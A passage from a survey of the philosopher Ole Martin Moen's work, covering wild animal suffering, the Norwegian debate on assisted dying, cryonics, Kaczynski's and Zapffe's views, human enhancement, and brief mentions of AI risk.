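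The reply about humanity's record is the weakest of these, because people can want to help animals without knowing how. People who feed hungry deer through one winter may leave more deer to starve in the next. Moen sees this difficulty in Jeff McMahan's idea of genetically turning carnivores into herbivores, since the prey might then multiply until they starved. The title of a later paper, *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, expresses the same pessimism. Yet Moen recommends ending rewilding projects, which bring back animals such as wolves and lynx, because he thinks they cause a lot of unnecessary suffering and cost money. By his own account, predation is only a small part of the problem, and deer that wolves don't eat may die more slowly of hunger. His main recommendation, to put the subject on the research agenda, is easier to defend, because even a modest chance of finding something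 that works would justify it.

Moen returned to farm animals in 2022, when he and Katrien Devolder published "Palliative Farming" in *The Journal of Ethics*. The title comes from palliative care, which relieves suffering without curing the patient.

### Assisted dying

The Norwegian word *dødshjelp* (assisted dying) covers both euthanasia, where a doctor ends a patient's life at the patient's request, and assisted suicide, where the patient takes a drug that the doctor has provided. Both are illegal in Norway. In their 2019 book *Aktiv dødshjelp*, Moen and Sterri concluded that the state should permit assisted dying and regulate it strictly. They have defended the book against Lars Johan Materstvedt in *Dødshjelp og tvangsfilosofi* (Sterri and Moen 2023) and against the medical ethicist Morten Magelssen in *Dødshjelp bør legaliseres i Norge* (Sterri and Moen 2025).

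Under their proposal, patients would have to be suffering unbearably, have no realistic prospect of improvement, and have made a competent and consistent choice without pressure from others. A doctor and a psychiatrist or psychologist would judge whether the patient's suffering and prospects met the standard.

Sterri and Moen support the proposal with two arguments. The first is that some lives are so bad that death is the best option left, and since outsiders often find it hard to know whether this is true of a particular person, that person's own wish should count heavily. It isn't always decisive, and they think we should refuse a young person who asks to die because of a broken heart. The second is that killing is normally wrong because it overrides the victim's will and takes away a good future, but neither reason applies to a patient who meets their conditions. Both reasons then count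 in favour of helping. *Om verdighet og valgfrihet* (2020), a review in the Norwegian psychologists' journal, describes the appeal to uncertainty as one of the book's main arguments, though the reviewer was still in doubt after reading it.

Magelssen thinks that Sterri and Moen seem to contradict themselves. He asks how doctors can overrule a patient who wants assisted dying if self-determination justifies it. Kleiven (2020) makes a more general version of the objection in *De to veiene til dødshjelp*. He claims that arguments for legalisation rest either on the patient's autonomy or on there being good reasons for the patient to die, and that both have radical consequences. If autonomy were enough, healthy adults would qualify, and if good reasons were enough, it would be unclear why the patient has to ask. Sterri and Moen reply that they require both. This is not a contradiction, since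 a hip operation also requires both a bad hip and the patient's consent.

Their conditions are harder to defend in cases of mental illness. Sterri and Moen think it may be a problem that the Netherlands allows assisted dying for psychiatric suffering, because we understand mental illness less well and can't easily tell who will recover. An article in Sykepleien, the Norwegian nurses' magazine, objects that criteria like theirs could lead to unfair treatment, and psychiatric patients seem to be the clearest example. Uncertainty, which was supposed to be a reason for listening to the patient, is here a reason for refusing the request. The two positions are compatible, since patients know best how their lives feel but may not know whether they will recover. Still, this caution will exclude some patients who never recover and go on suffering unbearably.

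Magelssen also objects on principle. By Sterri and Moen's account, he agrees that death is sometimes best for a patient and that doctors may then stop treatment, but he holds that they may never kill, because killing violates human dignity. Sterri and Moen grant that this view is consistent but find it hard to accept, since it would require a doctor who has a lethal injection at hand, and who agrees with the patient that a quick death would be best, to sit and wait. They add that if dignity just means that killing is always wrong, appealing to it only repeats the claim. Opponents would need to explain what about a person rules out killing her even at her own considered request.

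Sterri and Moen take the objection about pressure most seriously. Ida Lindtveit Røse of the Christian Democrats argues in ABC Nyheter's *Stortingsflertallet sier nei til aktiv dødshjelp* (2026) that the state must draw a line somewhere, and that some of those who qualify may feel pushed to choose assisted dying. Magelssen adds that our wishes depend so much on the people around us that nobody can be certain a wish to die is the patient's own. Sterri and Moen answer that this applies equally to a wish to live and to a wish to refuse treatment, which Magelssen respects. They want assessors to look for pressure from relatives, and they say there is little evidence of subtler social pressure in countries that have legalised assisted dying.

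Sterri and Moen's answer to Magelssen is convincing, but it doesn't fully meet Røse's concern. Legalisation gives patients a new option, and they may feel they have to justify turning it down. That feeling would be hard to detect, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. Sterri and Moen recognise this danger, writing that the mere offer could add to the burden of an already difficult life and make it unbearable.

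Doctors tend to answer that better care would make assisted dying unnecessary. Legeforeningen, the Norwegian Medical Association, wants politicians to strengthen palliative care first, and its ethical rules don't allow doctors to take part in assisted dying. Solsvik (2026), in *Eksperter*, reports that professors of palliative medicine also oppose legalisation and say they don't miss the option in their daily work. Sterri and Moen concede that if good care could make all suffering bearable, so few people would qualify that the risks might not be worth taking. But not everyone gets such care now, and Sterri and Moen think it is indefensible to refuse patients assisted dying because the state could have spent its money differently. They also note that Belgium improved its palliative care after legalising assisted dying. Their argument is strong for today's patients, but it implies that the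 case for legalisation will weaken as care improves.

Norwegian politicians are moving away from Moen's position. In March 2026 three Liberal members of parliament asked the government to examine whether and how Norwegian law could include a right to assisted dying. Their proposal, *Representantforslag 264 S* (Melby, Raja and Almeland), mentioned Norwegians who had travelled to Switzerland to die, which takes money and support that not everyone has. On the health committee only the right-wing Progress Party supported an inquiry, ABC Nyheter reported. The Socialist Left had proposed one in 2020 but now opposed it, according to *Partiet snudde om dødshjelp* (Aanensen, 2026). Parliament debated the matter on 17 November, for the first time in 28 years, and then voted (Aanensen, 2026, *Steile fronter på Stortinget om dødshjelp*). A majority had come out against an inquiry before the debate began.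 The proposal concerned only an inquiry, so the vote could not have legalised assisted dying.

### Strange cases and how to weigh reasons

"Why Good Work in Philosophical Bioethics Often Looks Strange", first published in 2022, defends philosophy that uses cases that may seem out of place in serious ethics. Moen's other papers use such cases, including shunned hairdressers and burning barns, to separate factors that occur together in real life. Selling sex, for example, occurs together with stigma, poverty and restrictive laws, so it is hard to see which of these causes the harm. The hairdresser example keeps the stigma but removes the sex. Similarly, the avalanche example keeps the injury but removes the person who caused it, and the puppy example keeps the easy rescue but removes the human victim.

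Critics of the prostitution paper called this way of arguing utopian because it abstracts from problems that accompany prostitution in practice. Moen replies that someone could have said the same about homosexuality half a century ago, when many people associated it with depression, disease and unstable families. We are now glad that some thinkers looked past those associations. This is a good reply to the view that abstraction is always a mistake, but Moen picked the example with hindsight, and a defender of a harmful practice could have made the same argument. An imaginary case can show that a factor matters, or could matter, but we need evidence to know how much it matters in practice.

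If a plausible premise leads to an implausible conclusion, we can accept the conclusion or give up the premise, and the argument alone doesn't settle which. Moen acknowledges this about casual sex. A reader of the paper on wild animals could likewise decide that emptying the forests is so clearly wrong that our duties to animals must be more limited than our judgment about the puppy implies. To choose, we have to ask which of the two judgments we have better reason to trust.

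Moen and Sterri's dispute with Magelssen is also partly about method. Magelssen divides the debate on assisted dying into five tracks: basic questions of life and death, the right to decide about one's own death, the helper's role, the medical facts, and legalisation, including other countries' experience of it. Sterri and Moen consider this a useful checklist but a poor method, because the tracks depend on one another. For example, whether legalisation damages trust in doctors is a question about the helper's role, but we can answer it only by looking at other countries. They prefer to set out the reasons in favour and then ask whether the objections, singly or together, outweigh them.

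Sterri and Moen are right that a decision requires some weighing of this kind, and that sorting arguments by topic can't replace it. But their method works best for objections that come in degrees, such as the risk of pressure or of mistaken diagnoses. Magelssen thinks the ban on killing limits what doctors may do even when everything else favours death. Sterri and Moen can fairly ask for a reason for such a limit, but if they ask how much it weighs, they already assume that he is wrong about what kind of reason it is.

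## Cryonics, human enhancement and the risk of extinction

Moen, who also defends assisted dying, defends cryonics in *The case for cryonics* (2015). Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them and restore their health.

### A small chance of a long life

Moen claims that cryonics has a small but non-negligible chance of working. He bases this on what we know about death and the effects of cold on living tissue, and on what we can expect from nanorobots, tiny machines that might one day repair cells. He also claims that even a small chance can make cryonics a rational choice, because burial and cremation offer none.

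Part of Moen's evidence, as Symons reports it in *The Ice Age cometh*, is that clinics already freeze and thaw human sperm, eggs and tissue. Moen thinks that reviving a whole person would take refinements and combinations of existing technologies, not radically new ones. That is optimistic, because a frozen egg is a single healthy cell, while a cryonics patient has billions of brain cells, has just died of something, and suffers further damage from the cooling. *Cryopreservation of Animals and Cryonics*, a scientific review, calls revival the hardest problem in the field. It reports that no study has tried to preserve and revive a whole animal, partly for legal reasons and partly because of pessimism about the practice. So nobody can rule out revival, but that doesn't show that it has a non-negligible chance.

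Symons quotes Moen as saying that it is rational to take a small chance "when the alternative is no chance at all". Taken literally, this would justify paying any price for any chance. Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona, charges $200,000 to preserve a body and has about 1,500 members, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *For $200,000 you can have your body cryogenically preserved after death* (2023). If revival would bring a thousand more years of life, a one-in-a-hundred chance of it is worth ten years on average, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance is worth about five weeks. Many people would pay $200,000 for ten more years, but few would pay it for five weeks. The argument therefore depends on how small the chance of revival is, which nobody knows.

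The buyer could also spend the money on people who would certainly benefit. Moen can reply that he is asking what is rational for the buyer out of self-interest. But Symons says that Moen also wants more investment in cryonics, which is harder to defend on hedonist grounds. If everyone's pleasure counts equally, it makes little difference whether the people enjoying the distant future are revived customers or people born then.

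*Cryonics for all?* (2020) asks why governments shouldn't support cryonics for everyone, or even require it, if signing up is rational for those who can afford it. It argues that respect for people's autonomy favours such policies. However, about 45,000 people die in Norway each year, and preserving them all at Alcor's price would cost roughly $9 billion annually. The price would probably fall, but a health service would still have to compare cryonics with treatments that are known to work.

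People often object to cryonics on the grounds that anyone who woke up centuries from now would have no friends left. That would be very sad, but people who lose everyone they know usually still want to live. A more serious problem is that the future might be terrible. Someone who chooses burial runs no risk of waking up in it, so cryonics could turn out worse than burial.

Moen also noticed that cryonics creates a puzzle for opponents of euthanasia, who often say that the goal of medicine is to prolong life. A patient whose disease is destroying her brain would have the best chance of revival if doctors preserved her before the damage became severe, so they would be ending her life early in an attempt to prolong it.

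### Kaczynski's fears and his double standard

Moen wrote two newspaper articles in 2011 about the Norwegian terrorist Anders Behring Breivik, one of them on his manifesto. *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019) discusses Ted Kaczynski, another terrorist who wrote a manifesto. Kaczynski, a former mathematician at Berkeley, killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995. He then got newspapers to print his 35,000-word manifesto on industrial society by threatening to kill more people.

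Kaczynski thought technology forces us to live in conditions very different from those in which humans evolved, and makes us depend on large systems we can't control. Since we no longer have to struggle for food and safety, we fill our time with "surrogate activities", such as scientific research or getting rich, which never fully satisfy us. Each new technology looks sensible when it arrives, but can have bad long-term effects. Cars were useful at first, for example, but cities then grew in ways that made it hard to get around on foot. He speculated that intelligent machines would either wipe us out or leave most of us living like domesticated animals, and concluded that revolutionaries should destroy industrial society by any means necessary.

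Moen agrees that we can't predict where technologies will lead, just as nobody could have known that the printing press would trigger the Reformation. He also agrees that technological progress is an arms race. Groups that hold back lose ground, so everyone has a reason to use a new technology before anyone knows how to regulate it. Moen points out that two prominent defenders of human enhancement have similar worries. Nick Bostrom fears that competition will produce powerful AI before we know how to handle it. Julian Savulescu, writing with Ingmar Persson, argues that our evolved aggression and short-sightedness make us unfit for the powers technology gives us.

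Moen's main objection is that Kaczynski applies a double standard. Kaczynski worries about power plants failing but not about rains failing, and about oppressive bureaucracies but not oppressive tribes. He admits that "primitive man" was powerless against disease, but says that primitive man could accept the risk stoically. Moen asks why people today can't be stoical about their problems too. Kaczynski's answer is that disease is nobody's fault, whereas technology is imposed on us. But this is a point about blame, and Kaczynski is supposed to be comparing how well people live. Moen's work on wild animals also relies on the idea that suffering is no less bad for having a natural cause. By an even-handed standard, technology must get credit for the fact that global life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century.

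This answers Kaczynski well, but not someone who values antibiotics and pianos and still believes that technology will probably kill us all. Moen's practical objections work better against that view. To prevent industry from ever returning, the revolutionaries would have to burn the advanced libraries, destroy the computers and imprison, brainwash or execute everyone with an advanced scientific education. They would have to do this in every country at roughly the same time, since Kaczynski himself argues that any country that kept its technology would gain an advantage. Kaczynski also insists that nobody can predict or control how a society develops, so it is inconsistent of him to expect revolutionaries to do so.

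Moen suspects Kaczynski didn't need to believe in the plan. If industrial life has almost no value, we have nothing to lose by fighting it, much like prisoners who try to escape from a concentration camp. Moen thinks Bostrom's and Savulescu's proposals are far more promising. They include stronger institutions, more international cooperation, and research on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He admits it is hard to tell how feasible these proposals are.

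### Zapffe's argument against having children

"Pessimism Counts in Favor of Biomedical Enhancement" (2021), which grew out of Moen's prize essay on Zapffe, considers a view on which we have nothing to lose. Moen uses "pessimism" to mean the view that life is very bad, not the expectation that plans will fail. Pessimism in this sense also differs from nihilism, the view that nothing matters, because life can be bad only if something matters.

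Zapffe thought that human intelligence was the source of the trouble. It helped our ancestors survive, but it also lets us foresee our own death, grasp how much suffering there is and demand a justification that the world can't give. He compared it to a sword without a handle, which cuts whoever uses it, and to the antlers of the Irish giant deer, which according to a popular story grew so large that the species died out. In his 1933 essay "The Last Messiah", a prehistoric hunter goes out for food, but a sense of brotherhood with the animals overcomes him. His people find him dead beside the waterhole.

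Most people don't feel like this hunter. Zapffe thinks this is because we suppress what we know. We keep dark thoughts away from children, anchor ourselves in a family, church or nation, and fill our days with distractions. In art, we instead face suffering and try to turn it into something beautiful. The claim about suppression makes Zapffe's pessimism hard to test, because he can dismiss anyone who reports being content as someone who suppresses well.

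Moen sets out the argument in *Norwegian Pessimistic Anti-Natalism*, on the Blog of the APA, the American Philosophical Association. It has three premises:

1. Human lives contain so much suffering and so little happiness that they tend not to be worth living.
2. Only extinction can end human suffering, because its cause lies in human nature, which social reform can't change.
3. It is wrong to create a life that one can't reasonably expect to be worth living.

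Zapffe never states the third premise, but he needs it to conclude that having children is wrong, a view philosophers call anti-natalism.

David Benatar, the best-known anti-natalist today, thinks that avoiding a bad life is good, while failing to create a happy one deprives nobody, since the person never exists. On his view, even a small amount of suffering can make it wrong to create a life that would be happy overall. Zapffe's argument, by contrast, depends on how much suffering lives contain, so it would no longer apply if lives became good enough. Moen uses this difference in his reply.

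### Why a pessimist might want enhancement

Biomedical enhancement uses biotechnology to improve people's capacities or well-being rather than to treat disease. Moen thinks a follower of Zapffe should strongly favour welfare enhancement, which would make people happier, but such a person shouldn't welcome every kind of enhancement. If intelligence makes us miserable, making people cleverer could make things worse. If life isn't worth living, there is little point in extending it, so a follower of Zapffe would have no reason to sign up for cryonics.

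Zapffe took human nature as given, apart from a brief remark that changing it through genetics was too speculative to matter. Moen argues that if biotechnology can change it, extinction is no longer the only way to end the suffering, and that the worse life is now, the more there is to gain. He adds that pessimism weakens the usual objections to enhancement. To a pessimist, the normal human condition is itself a sickness, so the principle that medicine should treat only the sick does not rule out enhancement. A pessimist also wants only a life worth living, not the perfection that critics call a misguided goal. The risk that enhancement might lead to extinction would not deter a pessimist like Zapffe, who thinks extinction would be better than going on as we are.

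Some invented numbers, which aren't Moen's, illustrate the last point. Suppose a technology is equally likely to give humanity a future worth 100 or to cause extinction, which is worth 0. The gamble is worth 50 on average. If our future without the technology is worth 60, we should not use it, but if that future is worth only 10, we should take the gamble. Zapffe would give our future a negative value, and the gamble would then be worth taking however small the chance of success.

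The argument gives people who think life is fairly good no new reason to want enhancement. They can still support it, but they should demand better odds. With a future worth 60, the chance of success would have to be above 60 percent. Many enhancements, such as a drug that lifts people's mood, probably carry no risk of extinction, and optimists can judge them by their ordinary effects. Persson and Savulescu argue that to survive we need moral enhancement, which would make people less violent and more cooperative. Moen doesn't argue that life is bad, and he says on the Blog of the APA that he doesn't share Zapffe's conclusion.

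Pessimists who took such a gamble would also be risking the lives of billions of people who are glad to be alive, and those people could reasonably object even if the pessimists' calculations were correct. Moen asks what a pessimist has reason to want, but not who may take the risk on behalf of everyone else. That second question matters because Kaczynski was also willing to risk other people's lives because of a judgment about modern life that few of them shared.

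Moen writes that pessimists have "everything to win, and nothing to lose", since extinction and successful enhancement would both be better than our present existence. But enhancement could make life worse. Suppose that our future is now worth −20, and that a technology has a 25% chance of producing a future worth 100, a 25% chance of causing extinction, worth 0, and a 50% chance of causing lasting misery, worth −100. The average is −25, so even Zapffe should refuse it. Life could plausibly get worse if a treatment extended lives without making them happier, or if a government used mood-altering drugs to keep people obedient. Zapffe's own story about the antlers illustrates how a useful trait can become disastrous. Pessimists therefore have good reason to start with reversible treatments for willing adults, and to be much more careful about genetic changes that children would inherit.

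Enhancement also has to be better than the anti-natalist's own solution, which is to stop having children. Moen argues that once technology can make lives good, nothing in Zapffe's philosophy implies that creating them is wrong. That seems right, but developing the technology might take generations. In the meantime, parents would have to keep creating lives that aren't worth living by Zapffe's standards, which would violate the third premise.

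Moen's better reply is that human extinction would not help wild animals. They would go on starving and being eaten, with nobody left to help them. He refers to the philosopher David Pearce, who wants humanity eventually to abolish suffering by redesigning ecosystems and rewriting the genomes of vertebrates. This gives pessimists a reason to keep humanity going, but also a reason to fear extinction caused by technology, since that too would leave the animals without help. Relying on this reply therefore makes it harder for Moen to say that pessimists have nothing to lose.

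A follower of Zapffe might object that using biotechnology to make people happier is just another way to suppress the truth. Moen answers, as one would expect of a hedonist, that if suffering itself is the problem, anything that reduces suffering reduces the problem. But he grants that Zapffe may have thought meaninglessness bad in itself too, and happier brain chemistry might not remove that. Moen's answer also raises a problem for Zapffe's first premise. If family, work and other distractions keep most people fairly content, then their lives really contain less suffering and may well be worth living already.

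### Transhumanism and effective altruism

Transhumanists think people should use technology to go beyond present human biological limits. Moen is clearly sympathetic to some of their ideas. He says that proposals like Pearce's arguably belong to transhumanism, and he considers some passages in Zapffe highly congenial to it. But he writes about transhumanists as a group in the debate and doesn't call himself one.

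He spoke about the subject often in 2017. OsloMet lists items from that year whose titles translate as "Transhumanism", "Forever young", "Should we accept ageing?", "Designer babies" and "To paradise with technology". Only the titles are available, not what he argued. In 2016 he published two short articles, "Bright New World" and "Smarter Babies", in a journal of healthcare ethics.

That year Moen also supervised a master's thesis in Oslo on radical enhancement, *From Humanity to Posthumanity* (Falao, 2016). Falao criticises the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who fears that radical enhancement would alienate us from ourselves, our families and experiences that humans value. Falao replies that being human doesn't oblige us to remain human, and that it isn't clear what being human means. He thinks Agar could accept enhancement if it came gradually over many generations. These are the student's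 views, but Moen makes a related point in a note to his paper on Zapffe. He writes that if suffering is what matters, we should ask whether future beings suffer, not whether they count as human.

Moen has reportedly signed up with Alcor to be preserved after his death. If so, he has acted on his own argument for cryonics. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank with transhumanist roots, carries *Episode #51*, the podcast interview about his Kaczynski paper. Neither signing up for cryonics nor giving the interview shows that he belongs to a movement or to the institute, and his CV lists no post in a transhumanist organisation.

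He lists none in effective altruism either. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. SiO's *Effective Altruism UiO*, a description of the student group at the University of Oslo, says that the group considers all kinds of causes and values all lives regardless of nationality, but doesn't mention Moen. His interests overlap with the movement's, since he has written about wild animals and about whether to give money to beggars, and in 2018 he took part in a panel on whom we should give to. But neither working on such questions nor being cited by effective altruists would make him an effective altruist.

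### What Moen has said about AI

In 2023 Moen joined a panel on chatbots, AI, literature and art, with a title that included the question of where it would all end. In 2025 he discussed "Intelligence and human dignity" with the philosopher Arne Johan Vetlesen and Hannah Winther at a philosophy festival in Kragerø, though it is unclear from the title whether the intelligence was artificial. Only the titles and the participants' names are available for these events, so we can't infer his views on the risks of AI from them.

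Near the end of his paper on Kaczynski, Moen writes that the development of biological weapons, nanoweapons and AI weapons makes terrorists a greater threat, possibly even to humanity's existence. He concludes that we urgently need new ways to discourage terrorism, and that philosophers can help by showing exactly where terrorists' reasoning goes wrong. He gives no evidence that this works, though it might reach people who find a manifesto persuasive but haven't yet acted on it. He also describes Bostrom's fear that AI itself could wipe out humanity, but doesn't say how likely he thinks that is.
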